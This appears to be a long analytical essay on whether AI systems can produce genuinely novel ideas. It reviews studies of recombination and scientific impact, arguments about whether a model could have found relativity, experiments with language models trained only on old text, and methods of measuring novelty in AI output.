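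In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked at which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. To identify unusual pairings, they compared how often each pair occurred with how often it occurred after they shuffled all the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of citations the same. In 1980, for instance, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and alongside *Life Sciences* far less often.

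They then sorted papers in two ways. A paper counted as conventional if its typical pairing was more common than that of the median paper, and as having an unusual streak if at least the rarest tenth of its pairings occurred less often than chance would predict. A hit was a paper in the top 5% by citations after eight years. These are the hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000:

| | With an unusual streak | Without one |
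|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Only 6.7% of papers were in the best group. The pattern held across decades and most fields, and it agrees with a theoretical result in *Recombinant Search* (Bardhi and Callander, 2026) that the best way to explore is to join a familiar idea from one field to a novel idea from another. The pattern doesn't prove that an unusual reference makes a paper better, since strong researchers may be more likely to write papers of this kind. Citations also measure attention, not only quality. Still, most of a high-impact paper can evidently be ordinary, and the ordinary part is the easiest for language models to produce.

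Uzzi and colleagues also found that 49.7% of papers by three or more authors contained unusual combinations of earlier work, compared with 36.1% of papers by single authors. This may be because one person's knowledge limits the combinations they can see. A language model trained on text from every field doesn't have quite the same limit, although it may not use the breadth of its training.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation* (Kaplan and Vakili, 2015) measured the novelty of patents separately from their economic value, because citations can't be used to tell a new idea from a useful one. The study covered 2,384 families of patents on fullerenes (cage-like carbon molecules) and carbon nanotubes. A program sorted the words of the abstracts into 100 topics, such as reinforced golf balls and DNA detectors. Kaplan and Vakili counted a patent as novel if it was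 among the first to give substantial weight to a topic, and took citations from later patents as a sign of economic value.

Of the patents studied, 189 started topics and 109 were in the top 5% by citations, but only 20 did both. With everything else at its average, starting a topic raised the chance of reaching the top 5% from 2.4% to 7.2%. The topic-starting patents drew on earlier patents from closer and fewer technological classes than the rest did. Distant combinations were directly associated with more citations but also with fewer new topics, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The study covers only one field, and new vocabulary in an abstract is an imperfect sign of a new idea, but the results are evidence against the common assumption that the newest ideas come from joining remote fields. People who know one area deeply may be better at noticing its problems.

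### Ideas that replace other ideas

Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, reject recombination as an account of breakthroughs. They argue that breakthroughs compete with earlier ideas and replace them. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb is a better source of light, and Einstein's account of space and time made Newton's obsolete. They argue that combining unrelated things doesn't produce breakthroughs either. A microwave oven with a television in it would be new, but it wouldn't replace ordinary microwaves or televisions.

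To test this, they gave each of 34.8 million journal articles two scores. The first was the distance between the two least related fields in its reference list. The second was a disruption score, which is high if later papers cite the article without citing its sources. Articles that spanned more distant fields were less disruptive, in all disciplines and periods. When Li, Lin and Wu compared earlier and later versions of 3,382 papers, those that broadened also became less disruptive.

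Some of this effect may come from how the score is calculated. A paper that broadens usually adds references, and the score falls when later papers cite them. Even if the whole effect is real, it concerns distant combinations. Kaplan and Vakili, who got a similar result for new topics, count narrow search as recombination of similar things. Li, Lin and Wu found that 48% of disruptive papers were in the same field as their most influential reference, as one would expect if much of the best recombination is local.

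A combination of ideas can also replace one of its sources. Edison's network copied the layout of the gas system and then displaced gas lighting. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) builds replacement into a combinatorial model in which combinations vary in quality and a new one matters if it is better than the best one already in use. The objection still applies to advances that change what counts as a good answer, which the philosopher Margaret Boden calls transformational creativity. A search that scores every combination by the old standard could miss such an advance even if all its parts were available.

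### Components that come from the world

Discoveries such as radioactivity are harder to explain as recombination. In 1896 the French physicist Henri Becquerel wanted to know whether uranium salts, which glow after exposure to light, also gave off the X-rays that Wilhelm Röntgen had discovered a few months before. He wrapped a photographic plate in black paper, put the salts on top and planned to leave them in the sun. The weather was cloudy, so he put everything in a drawer. When he developed the plate anyway, he found a strong image. The uranium had been giving off radiation without sunlight.

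Every part of the experiment came from earlier work, so recombination explains quite well why Becquerel ran it. It doesn't explain the result, which was not in any combination of the ideas available in 1895. Fullerenes are a similar case. In 1985 Harold Kroto, Robert Curl and Richard Smalley were vaporising graphite with a laser, partly to learn about the chemistry of stars, when they found an unexpectedly stable molecule of 60 carbon atoms. The patents Kaplan and Vakili studied show what inventors later did with this new component, but not where it came from.

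Premise 3 is therefore true of newly found phenomena, but this doesn't separate people from machines in the way the argument requires. Becquerel could not have found radioactivity by thinking harder about what he had read. A language model without a laboratory has the same limitation as a scholar who only reads, while software that can choose experiments and use the results does not.

New phenomena matter to growth partly because each adds a component that can combine with all the others. Adding one technology code to the Patent Office's 161,000 creates 161,000 new pairs. But the existing codes already allow about 13 billion pairs, and the United States had granted only around eight million patents by 2010. Most of the untried pairs are surely useless, like the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example, and nobody knows how many good ones are left. Without new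 phenomena, an economy might still go on inventing for a very long time, but only by combining a fixed set of components.

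## Whether a model could have found relativity

The best defence of premise 3 grants that most inventions recombine existing things and relies on the few ideas that change how people think about a subject. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and computers, described three kinds in *The Creative Mind* (1990). Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new things that the existing rules allow. Bach, for example, wrote preludes and fugues in all 24 major and minor keys. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as Arnold Schoenberg did around 1908 when he began to write music in no key. A listener who judged Schoenberg by Bach's rules would hear mistakes, and a search that judges results by the old rules can miss such a change for the same reason.

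The historian of science Thomas Kuhn drew a similar line. He argued that the scientists of a period share a paradigm, which settles what questions are worth asking, which concepts to use and what counts as a good explanation. They mostly do normal science, solving puzzles within the paradigm, until so many unexplained results pile up that a new paradigm replaces it. 虎嗅's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, uses Kuhn and the example of special relativity to argue that language models can do only normal science, because they learn what is plausible from old text.

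In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that they sent light along two perpendicular paths and looked for a tiny difference in travel time, but found none. Many physicists still believed in the ether, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shrink by just enough to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein instead started from the postulates that the laws of physics and the speed of light in a vacuum are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity.

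The deduction that follows is school algebra. In a thought experiment, a clock ticks whenever a pulse of light completes a round trip between two mirrors a distance L apart. For someone holding the clock, a tick takes 2L/c, where c is the speed of light. For someone who sees the clock fly past sideways at speed v, the pulse follows a longer, slanted path. Its speed is still c, so the tick must last longer, and Pythagoras's theorem gives its duration as 2L/c divided by √(1 − v²/c²). At 60% of the speed of light, each tick lasts 1.25 times as long.

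Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had equations like these. But Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that Poincaré called the altered time "fictitious", whereas Einstein took it to be "time plain and simple". Lorentz's final theory and Einstein's predict the same measurements, so no experiment could have given a learner a reason to prefer Einstein's.

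### Why the data gave no reason to replace Newton

Zahavy's main example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He builds his argument on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from this bag, then these beans are white. Induction infers a rule from cases and results. If every handful from the bag so far has been white, then probably all the beans in it are white. Abduction proposes an explanation for a result. If these beans on the table are white, then perhaps they came from the bag.

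Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that Einstein needed abduction. Induction would not have worked because Newton's theory was almost perfectly accurate. Its one known failure was that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted. Mercury travels through about 540 million arcseconds in that time, so the error was about one part in 12 million. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. That was a sensible guess, since Urbain Le Verrier had predicted the position of Neptune in 1846 from similar oddities in the orbit of Uranus. A program that improved its theory by reducing prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and adding a small planet would have been simpler than revising the theory of space and time.

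Deduction would not have worked either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy thinks Einstein found the crucial one by imagining a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of a hammer and a coin, the floor reaches both at the same moment, as if gravity had pulled them down equally. In Newton's physics, objects fall at the same rate on earth because the mass that resists acceleration happens to equal the mass that gravity acts on, an equality that experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion. Einstein concluded that the equality was no coincidence, and that within a small region gravity and acceleration are the same thing, which is now called the equivalence principle.

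One consequence is that gravity bends light, because a beam crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve towards the floor. If the box is three metres wide and accelerates as fast as things fall on earth, the beam drops by about 5 × 10^−16 metres, less than the radius of a proton, so nobody could have discovered the effect by measuring it in a laboratory. Astronomers first confirmed it in 1919 by observing starlight passing the sun.

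Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly have done the deductive part, deriving the rest of the theory from seven physical requirements that Einstein had settled on. These include the equivalence principle and the condition that the theory reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations in 1913 but wrongly concluded that they did not reduce to Newton's, which delayed them by two years. Zahavy expects that a system testing subsets of the assumptions could have found the mistake. He also thinks AI could notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism contradicts Newton's absolute time. But he considers a language model "structurally incapable" of choosing the axioms that resolve such a conflict. He attributes that choice to Einstein's physical sense of falling, and suggests that AI would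 need a simulated world in which it can act.

These concessions leave only a narrow gap. A system that can find the contradiction and drop assumptions one at a time will eventually drop absolute time, which is a transformation in Boden's sense. It then has to tell that candidate from many bad ones, and Mercury's orbit could have helped. In November 1915 Einstein showed that his finished equations gave the missing 43 arcseconds without adjustment, whereas the 1913 draft had given only 18. Such a small anomaly is an excellent test of a complete theory, though a poor guide for improving one step by step. The lack of an error signal is therefore a much stronger objection to gradual improvement than to proposing many theories and testing each, although deriving each theory's prediction for Mercury would take substantial work.

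The best experimental support for Zahavy is a study of orbits that he cites, by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, they trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The laws of gravity they recovered from the model were wrong and differed from one system to another. So a model can fail to find a simple law even when it has plenty of data. However, this model had seen only orbits and had no physics books to draw on.

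The claim that language models can't perform abduction is too strong. In Peirce's narrow sense, they do it whenever they suggest what might be causing a patient's symptoms or a program's crash. Zahavy extends the term to inventing a new rule, but he accepts that the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer the hidden rule linking a few pairs of coloured grids, test the explanatory half of Einstein's thought experiment. OpenAI's o3 solved about three quarters of a held-out set of these puzzles in December 2024.

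### Quantum theory began with an interpolation

Several replies to Zahavy reject the idea that new axioms require a body. In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Balani and Panda cite Max Planck, who in 1900 proposed that matter exchanges energy with light of frequency ν only in units of hν, where h is a constant. His proposal didn't depend on a sensation of falling or any other sensation. They add that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only one, because Richard Feynman later reached the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. Feynman already knew the answer and had physics that did not exist in 1915, so his derivation doesn't show that anyone could have taken that route then.

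Balani and Panda think that to make such a discovery, a system must face physical consequences for its errors. They claim that Planck had no data to compress and was reacting to classical physics' absurd prediction that a hot object emits infinite energy, but he was working from new measurements. Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had just measured radiation at long wavelengths and found that the accepted formula, Wien's law, failed there. Planck constructed an expression that matched Wien's law at high frequencies and the new data at low ones, and presented it in October 1900. In modern notation it differs from Wien's law only by a "− 1" in the denominator. In his Nobel lecture, Planck described it as a lucky interpolation.

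He then spent about eight weeks looking for a reason why the formula worked, and found one by borrowing Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the ways to share energy among many particles. The method divided energy into small packets for convenience, but Planck got the right formula only if the packets kept a definite size. At first he regarded the packets as a formal device. Einstein began to treat them as physically real in 1905.

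Quantum theory, one of the largest conceptual changes in physics, grew out of interpolation, a borrowed method and someone else's reinterpretation. Each of these steps resembles what models do much more than the finished theory does. A defender of premise 4 would also prefer this example to relativity, because quantum theory led to the transistor and the laser, whereas general relativity has few practical uses beyond correcting the clocks of navigation satellites.

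Balani and Panda do cite evidence of a real weakness. In one set of experiments, models' accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as causal questions got harder, but the spread of their predicted probabilities hardly changed. If a system is no less certain when it is wrong, there is little to prompt it to revise its assumptions. They also describe a benchmark on which models formed good hypotheses about simple invented worlds but did much worse as the worlds grew more complex. This suggests that models can do abduction, but unreliably.

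### Four ways to gain a mathematical concept

Zahavy limits his account of bodily simulation to physics. The mathematician Silvère Gangloff, of the University of Ostrava, takes up mathematics in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (August 2026). He argues that there is no single jump, describes four ways in which mathematics has gained concepts, and thinks that skill at one probably does not carry over to the others.

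Some innovations turn an existing practice into an object of study. In 1936 Turing considered a clerk doing calculations by fixed rules and defined an abstract machine that did the same, which gave computation an exact meaning. Gangloff thinks that a program could score proposed definitions by how many theorems follow from them, but that nothing in its training would lead it to single out the clerk's routine as something to define.

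Mathematicians also borrow concepts from science. In the 1950s they could not tell whether two random processes, such as endless coin flips and endless die rolls, were the same process under different labels. Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted the physicists' idea of entropy to settle many such cases. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip and a fair die 2.58 bits per roll, so no relabelling can turn one into the other. Gangloff is cautiously optimistic that AI could make discoveries of this kind if it could experiment in a realistic simulated world.

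Other concepts are by-products of solving a problem. Here Gangloff distinguishes finding an example from finding a new kind of object. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve programs are good at finding examples, and have produced record-breaking arrangements of points and faster ways to multiply matrices. But Évariste Galois could not have learned from any list of examples which equations of the fifth degree have solutions expressible in roots. He had to attach to each equation a group, which is a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions, and the answer depended on the group's structure.

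Finally, mathematicians connect distant fields. A neural network can do part of this when both fields already have quantities to compare. In 2021, such a network found a correlation between algebraic and geometric properties of knots, which mathematicians then explained with a theorem. Where no common quantities exist, somebody has to invent them, and Gangloff thinks current systems can't.

In his view, AI systems can search through objects of a known type but fail when they have to invent a new type. He calls this a limit on what they can reach, which more computing power would not remove. But he admits that this depends on their being recombination engines, which he infers from the pattern of their successes and says is "not proved outright". He calls his claim "a bet that could lose", and would concede if a system proposed a new category of object that later proved fruitful.

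The pattern is also less clear than it was. Gangloff wrote that nearly all the headline results of self-directed systems were examples or constructions, but AI has since proved major theorems that cover every case of a kind. According to 张, Mullainathan saw some small new abstractions even in AI's May 2026 refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, although he thought the solution still drew together ideas from the existing literature.

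The idea of a fixed type also has a difficulty. Gangloff accepts that every new definition consists of older terms. The definition of a group fits in a sentence or two, and a program that writes definitions in ordinary language or code can write that one, so the space it searches already includes groups. The program lacks a good way to recognise that this definition, out of an enormous number, is worth keeping. That is a severe problem, but better search and better judgement could reduce it, so it isn't a limit of the kind he describes.

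### Which year to stop at

A more direct approach is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would stop the training text at 1911 and ask for general relativity, adding, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). He has also suggested stopping at 1901 and asking for special relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test using other known breakthroughs.

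The choice of year changes what the test measures. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. A model trained on all the physics up to the end of 1911 could read the axiom that Zahavy considers the hardest step. It would still have to work out that gravity is a curvature of space and time, and then find the equations.

Misra's version, in which the model has all the physics from before 1915, is an even easier test. That physics includes the 1913 paper in which Grossmann considered nearly the right equations and rejected them by mistake. Good reviewers routinely find errors in published arguments, so Misra's prediction that a model will never derive relativity is more likely to be wrong than it sounds. A model with only the physics up to 1901 would face a much harder test, although it would still have Michelson and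 Morley's result and Lorentz's idea that moving objects shrink.

Few people would pass any of these tests. Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström both tried to reconcile gravity with special relativity before 1915, with access to the same journals as Einstein, and their theories turned out to be wrong. David Hilbert came close to the final equations only after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem. As a standard for innovation, the test therefore makes premise 4 as hard to believe as Wolf's standard does. But humanity as a whole did find relativity, so the fair comparison is with a very large number of attempts by a model, each checked against Mercury's orbit.

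### Models trained only on old text

Several groups trained such models in 2026. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues compared them in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper that introduced their own TypewriterLM:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Training text | School science questions right | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% | 5.6% |
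| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% | 34.5% |

The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing gets about a quarter of them right. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, got 77%. For the last column, models had to give the year of an event from before their cutoff and explain it.

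GPT-1900 belongs to Machina Mirabilis, a project by the independent researcher Michael Hla. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, to see whether it would arrive at quantum theory and special and general relativity. According to 张, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without following its reasoning. The idea may not have been new either, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles and nineteenth-century books discussed his theory.

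Hla also gave Machina Mirabilis the thought experiment about the accelerating box, and it still didn't arrive at general relativity. By Zahavy's account, the thought experiment is the step that a model can't take on its own, and the rest is deduction. Machina Mirabilis had about a fiftieth of GPT-3's parameters and struggled with school science. It evidently failed at the deduction, so we can infer little from the result about whether a stronger model could supply the axiom.

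The training text was also poorly suited to learning physics. *GPT-1905*, the page for a later model in the same series, lists about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers, but much of the important physics of the period was in German journals. TypewriterLM's text includes scientific papers from the Royal Society, but they make up only 0.13% of it, and 97.7% comes from books in Harvard's library.

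A larger model would be a better test, but Luo and colleagues note that the supply of old text is finite. Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) introduced in April, was trained on 260 billion tokens, a total it reached partly by including text up to the end of 1930. Newspapers had covered relativity by then, so Talkie cannot test for that discovery, though it can test for later ones. Levine and colleagues also ask whether a model that has never seen a computer program can learn to write one. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 is no substitute, because such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

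If a date-limited model did produce relativity, the first suspicion would be that later text had leaked into its training. Talkie, for example, correctly named who was American president in 1936. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that dated a whole journal by its first issue, which let later volumes into the training data. They measured leakage of at most 0.9% on events after each model's cutoff, but such tests will rarely detect a leak in a model that retains little of its training text. Later knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to answer questions. GPT-1900 was trained to do so partly on answers written by a modern language model.

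Relativity is an especially bad subject for a test because it is so famous. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a modern model with 20 billion parameters on five episodes, three historical and two invented, in which a new interpretation competed with a more conventional explanation. The model picked out the reinterpretation 87% of the time when the episodes kept their names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when every name and symbol was replaced. For Einstein against Lorentz, the score stayed at 100% because the expression √(1 − v²/c²) is recognisable whatever the letters are. Each condition had only 60 trials, but the drop is large and suggests that this model was mostly recognising history.

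Wolf has suggested testing a model on a recent discovery made after its training. This would avoid both the shortage of old text and the fame of relativity, and would allow the use of a full-sized modern model. But choosing the discovery would be difficult, since it can take years to tell which new idea has changed a field. Planck, for example, did not see at first what his packets of energy meant.

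## How novelty is defined and measured

Two people can agree on every fact about a piece of AI output and still disagree about whether it is new. They may differ about who it has to be new to, what to compare it with, whether to judge the wording or the underlying method, and whether it also has to be useful. Every measure of novelty depends on answers to these questions, and studies of AI sometimes reach opposite results because they use different answers.

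Suppose a chatbot proposes a way to estimate how many mistakes remain in a long report. Two reviewers check the report separately. One finds 20 mistakes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the mistakes the first one found, so they probably found about half of all the mistakes, which puts the total at about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The chatbot calls this "echo counting" because it relies on mistakes that come up twice.

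Biologists call the method capture-recapture and have used it for more than a century to estimate how many fish live in a body of water. They mark one catch, release it and check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers began applying the method to lists of bugs in the early 1990s.

### Four choices

Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. A student who worked out echo counting alone would have had an idea that was psychologically novel but not historically novel. Premise 3 concerns what recombination can produce, and a rediscovery is good evidence about that. If a model trained only on text from before 1911 derived general relativity, it would hardly matter that Einstein had derived it first. Premise 4 concerns growth, and a rediscovery adds little to an economy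 that already has the idea, unless it reaches people who didn't know about it. Even psychological novelty is doubtful for the chatbot, since its training text almost certainly described capture-recapture.

Establishing that an idea is historically novel would require comparing it with everything that anyone has ever done. Patent examiners attempt something like this, but most researchers use a smaller collection, such as the model's training text, a sample of the web or recent papers in one field. Echo counting, for example, might be new among papers about chatbots but familiar in papers about fish. Researchers can also ask a model questions whose answers nobody has published, as First Proof did in 2026 with mathematics problems.

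Whether something counts as novel also depends on the level of detail at which it is judged. The phrase "echo counting" may be new even though the arithmetic is old. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, count an idea as novel if it combines known elements in a way nobody has tried or applies them in a new setting. By that definition, much of what a model writes could be novel even if premise 2 were true of all of it.

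Most psychologists define creativity as novelty plus appropriateness. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also treats novelty as necessary but not sufficient. If novelty were enough, a page of random letters would count as highly creative. But premise 4 depends on whether novelty is worth anything by itself, and a measure that combines novelty with appropriateness can't show that.

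### Matching the wording

The simplest way to measure novelty is to search for the same words in other texts. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* to build a score called the Creativity Index, which compares a text with about 900 million web documents. They choose a length, say five words, and call a word unique if no run of five or more words that includes it appears in those documents. They calculate the share of unique words, repeat this for longer and longer runs, and add up the shares.

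Suppose the chatbot's proposal includes this sentence: "Two reviewers sweep the report alone, and the echoes between their lists reveal the size of the silent remainder." If "reveal the size of the" is its only run of five or more words that appears on the web, then 14 of the 19 words (74%) are unique at a length of five. At lengths of six or more, all 19 are. The sentence would score high, although it describes a method from the nineteenth century.

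Lu and colleagues compared professional and historical authors with five language models, including GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The human authors scored 66.2% higher on the index on average. The gap was largest for speeches, at 115.3%, and smallest for poems, at 31.1%. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made almost no difference to its score. Training models with rewards based on human ratings lowered their scores by an average of 30.1%.

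These results depend on which documents the search includes. Hemingway's own novels would score zero if the search included copies of them, so Lu and colleagues removed every document that copied, quoted or cited the text they were scoring. A model's score can also be too high if it was trained on private or more recent text, because it can copy from that text without the search finding a match.

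The larger difficulty is that rare wording is often bad. Saakyan and colleagues collected 8,618 ratings from 26 professional writers, who judged expressions in short pieces of fiction, some by people and some by AI. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it novel and thought it made sense both by itself and in context. About 91% of the expressions with the rarest wording failed this test. One that failed, from GPT-5, described a character who prayed "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A writer judged "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" creative, despite its ordinary wording, because of what it foreshadowed.

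The 91% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the writers found few expressions of any kind novel. They rated expressions novel about 7% of the time overall, and rated the rarest wording creative about 9% of the time. Rare wording is therefore very weak evidence of creativity, and probably even weaker evidence of original ideas. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found that in problem solving and research proposals, texts with original ideas didn't necessarily contain more unusual runs of words.

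### Distance in meaning

To catch paraphrases, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a passage so that passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 if they point the same way. In their study of the SmolLM models, Davydov and colleagues define novelty as 1 minus the highest cosine between a model's output and any passage in its training text. In practice, they use a fast search to find the 100 closest passages and a more careful program to score them again. They then divide each similarity score by the median score of comparable human writing, so 1 means the output is as close to the training text as a person's writing usually is.

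Correct answers to school mathematics problems stayed close to the training text, as one would expect when there are few ways to explain a calculation. Answers to general questions departed further from it. The smaller of two SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than the larger one, so greater novelty does not necessarily indicate greater ability.

In one example from Davydov and colleagues, the more novel answer is also the more misleading one. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the basic version of the larger model answered that it isn't harmful. This answer was 4.88 times as close to the training text as the typical reference answer. The version trained to follow instructions answered that gum can block the digestive system and is best avoided. That answer scored only 0.51, which made it far more novel. The researchers count both answers as correct, but swallowed gum nearly always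 passes through without trouble.

Matching words and comparing meanings also gave opposite results for later training. The Creativity Index, which matches words, fell after training on human ratings, while Davydov's measure of novelty, which compares meanings, rose after training to follow instructions. The two studies used different models and different kinds of training, so both results may be right. A model could also plausibly pick up stock phrases while its content moved further from its sources. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found a smaller drop when they counted paraphrases as matches. Anyone asking whether this training makes models less original should first specify whether they mean wording or content.

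Embeddings reflect a passage's topic at least as much as its method. A passage about reviewers and reports would probably be far from one about marked fish, even though the calculation is the same. Echo counting could therefore seem novel by this measure too, unless the search included a paper on counting bugs.

### Creativity tests

Researchers now give models creativity tests from psychology. In the Divergent Association Task, the participant lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and subtracts the cosine similarity of the word vectors from 1 for each of the 21 pairs. The score is the average of these values multiplied by 100. The test takes a few minutes and needs no human raters. People who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests.

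Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared the scores of 100,000 people with those of many models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Several models beat the human average. When set to choose words more randomly, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of people. But the more creative half of the people scored higher, on average, than any model.

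That last comparison favours people a little, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the more creative half of people by their scores on the same test but averaged all of each model's answers. In the same study, GPT-4 used the word "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, used "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people was "car", at 1.4%. Each of GPT-4's lists was varied, but its thousandth list added very little to the first. Stories that people write with AI help also tend to resemble one another. A test that scores one answer at a time can't detect this repetition, although the number of different ideas is what matters to a laboratory that can try only a few.

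The test also doesn't measure whether answers make sense. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, drew nouns at random from an electronic dictionary and scored them alongside the answers of leading models. No family of models beat the random words. Models usually scored higher when the instructions named the test and told them to maximise their score, so the scores partly reflect familiarity with the test. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* covers 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters. Its results may therefore reflect the limits of the test more than the limits of scale.

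A high score is informative for people because they don't normally answer by picking random words from a dictionary. A program can do that, so the evidence that supports the test for people doesn't carry over to programs. Nakajima and colleagues propose a version in which every word must also relate to a given noun. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Smaller models often did best on this version, while the more advanced ones chose words that were more relevant but less varied.

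People who worked on the same study can disagree about what such scores show. Isaacs (2026), in *Is AI more creative than humans?*, interviewed two researchers who co-wrote a study in which models produced significantly more original ideas than people did. Mohit Bhandari, a surgeon, said people were still more creative, while Goran Calic, a management researcher, said it depended on the task. Bhandari added that "we don't even know if the ways we measure creativity are accurate".

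### Blind ratings by experts

Scientific ideas seem to need expert judges. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of ideas from experts and from a language model. They recruited 49 researchers in language processing to write one proposal each, on topics such as reducing factual errors in chatbots. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now obsolete, searched the literature, generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, discarded duplicates, which left only about 200, and ranked the rest. Another program rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing where they came from.

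On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, but the human proposals were not their writers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in only the top 43% of their own ideas. The expert reviewers also agreed little with one another. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed with the choice 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

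A follow-up tested whether the ratings held. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher worked for about 100 hours and wrote a short paper, and a new group of experts reviewed the results blind:

| Average novelty rating | As a proposal | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
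| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |

Carrying out an idea can't change which papers came before it. Any papers that appeared in the meantime should have affected the human ideas as well. The most likely explanation is that the first reviewers were partly rating how original a proposal sounded, and that AI proposals sounded more original than they were. The final difference between the two groups was not significant, so these studies give no good reason to think that either source's ideas were more novel.

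### Searching for the source

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI proposals were plagiarised and to look for the originals. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals from the 2024 program, four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by a system called The AI Scientist. They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a direct copy of a method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method combined parts of two or three earlier papers.

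The experts gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed 12 of these, or 24% of all the documents. Only two documents got a 1. One of the copies was among the examples from 2024. It proposed a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers, and each part of its method corresponded to a part of a paper published in 2023. It had a "resonance graph" in place of the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a standard term for a table of how strongly things are connected. The experts who rated the proposal in the first study didn't notice, probably because nobody had asked them to look for copying.

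Programs are much worse at this. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and tested whether software could detect them. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each recognised about 89% of the copies when shown the source alongside. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, the rates fell to 68.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for Claude. In a test of 36 copies, the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none.

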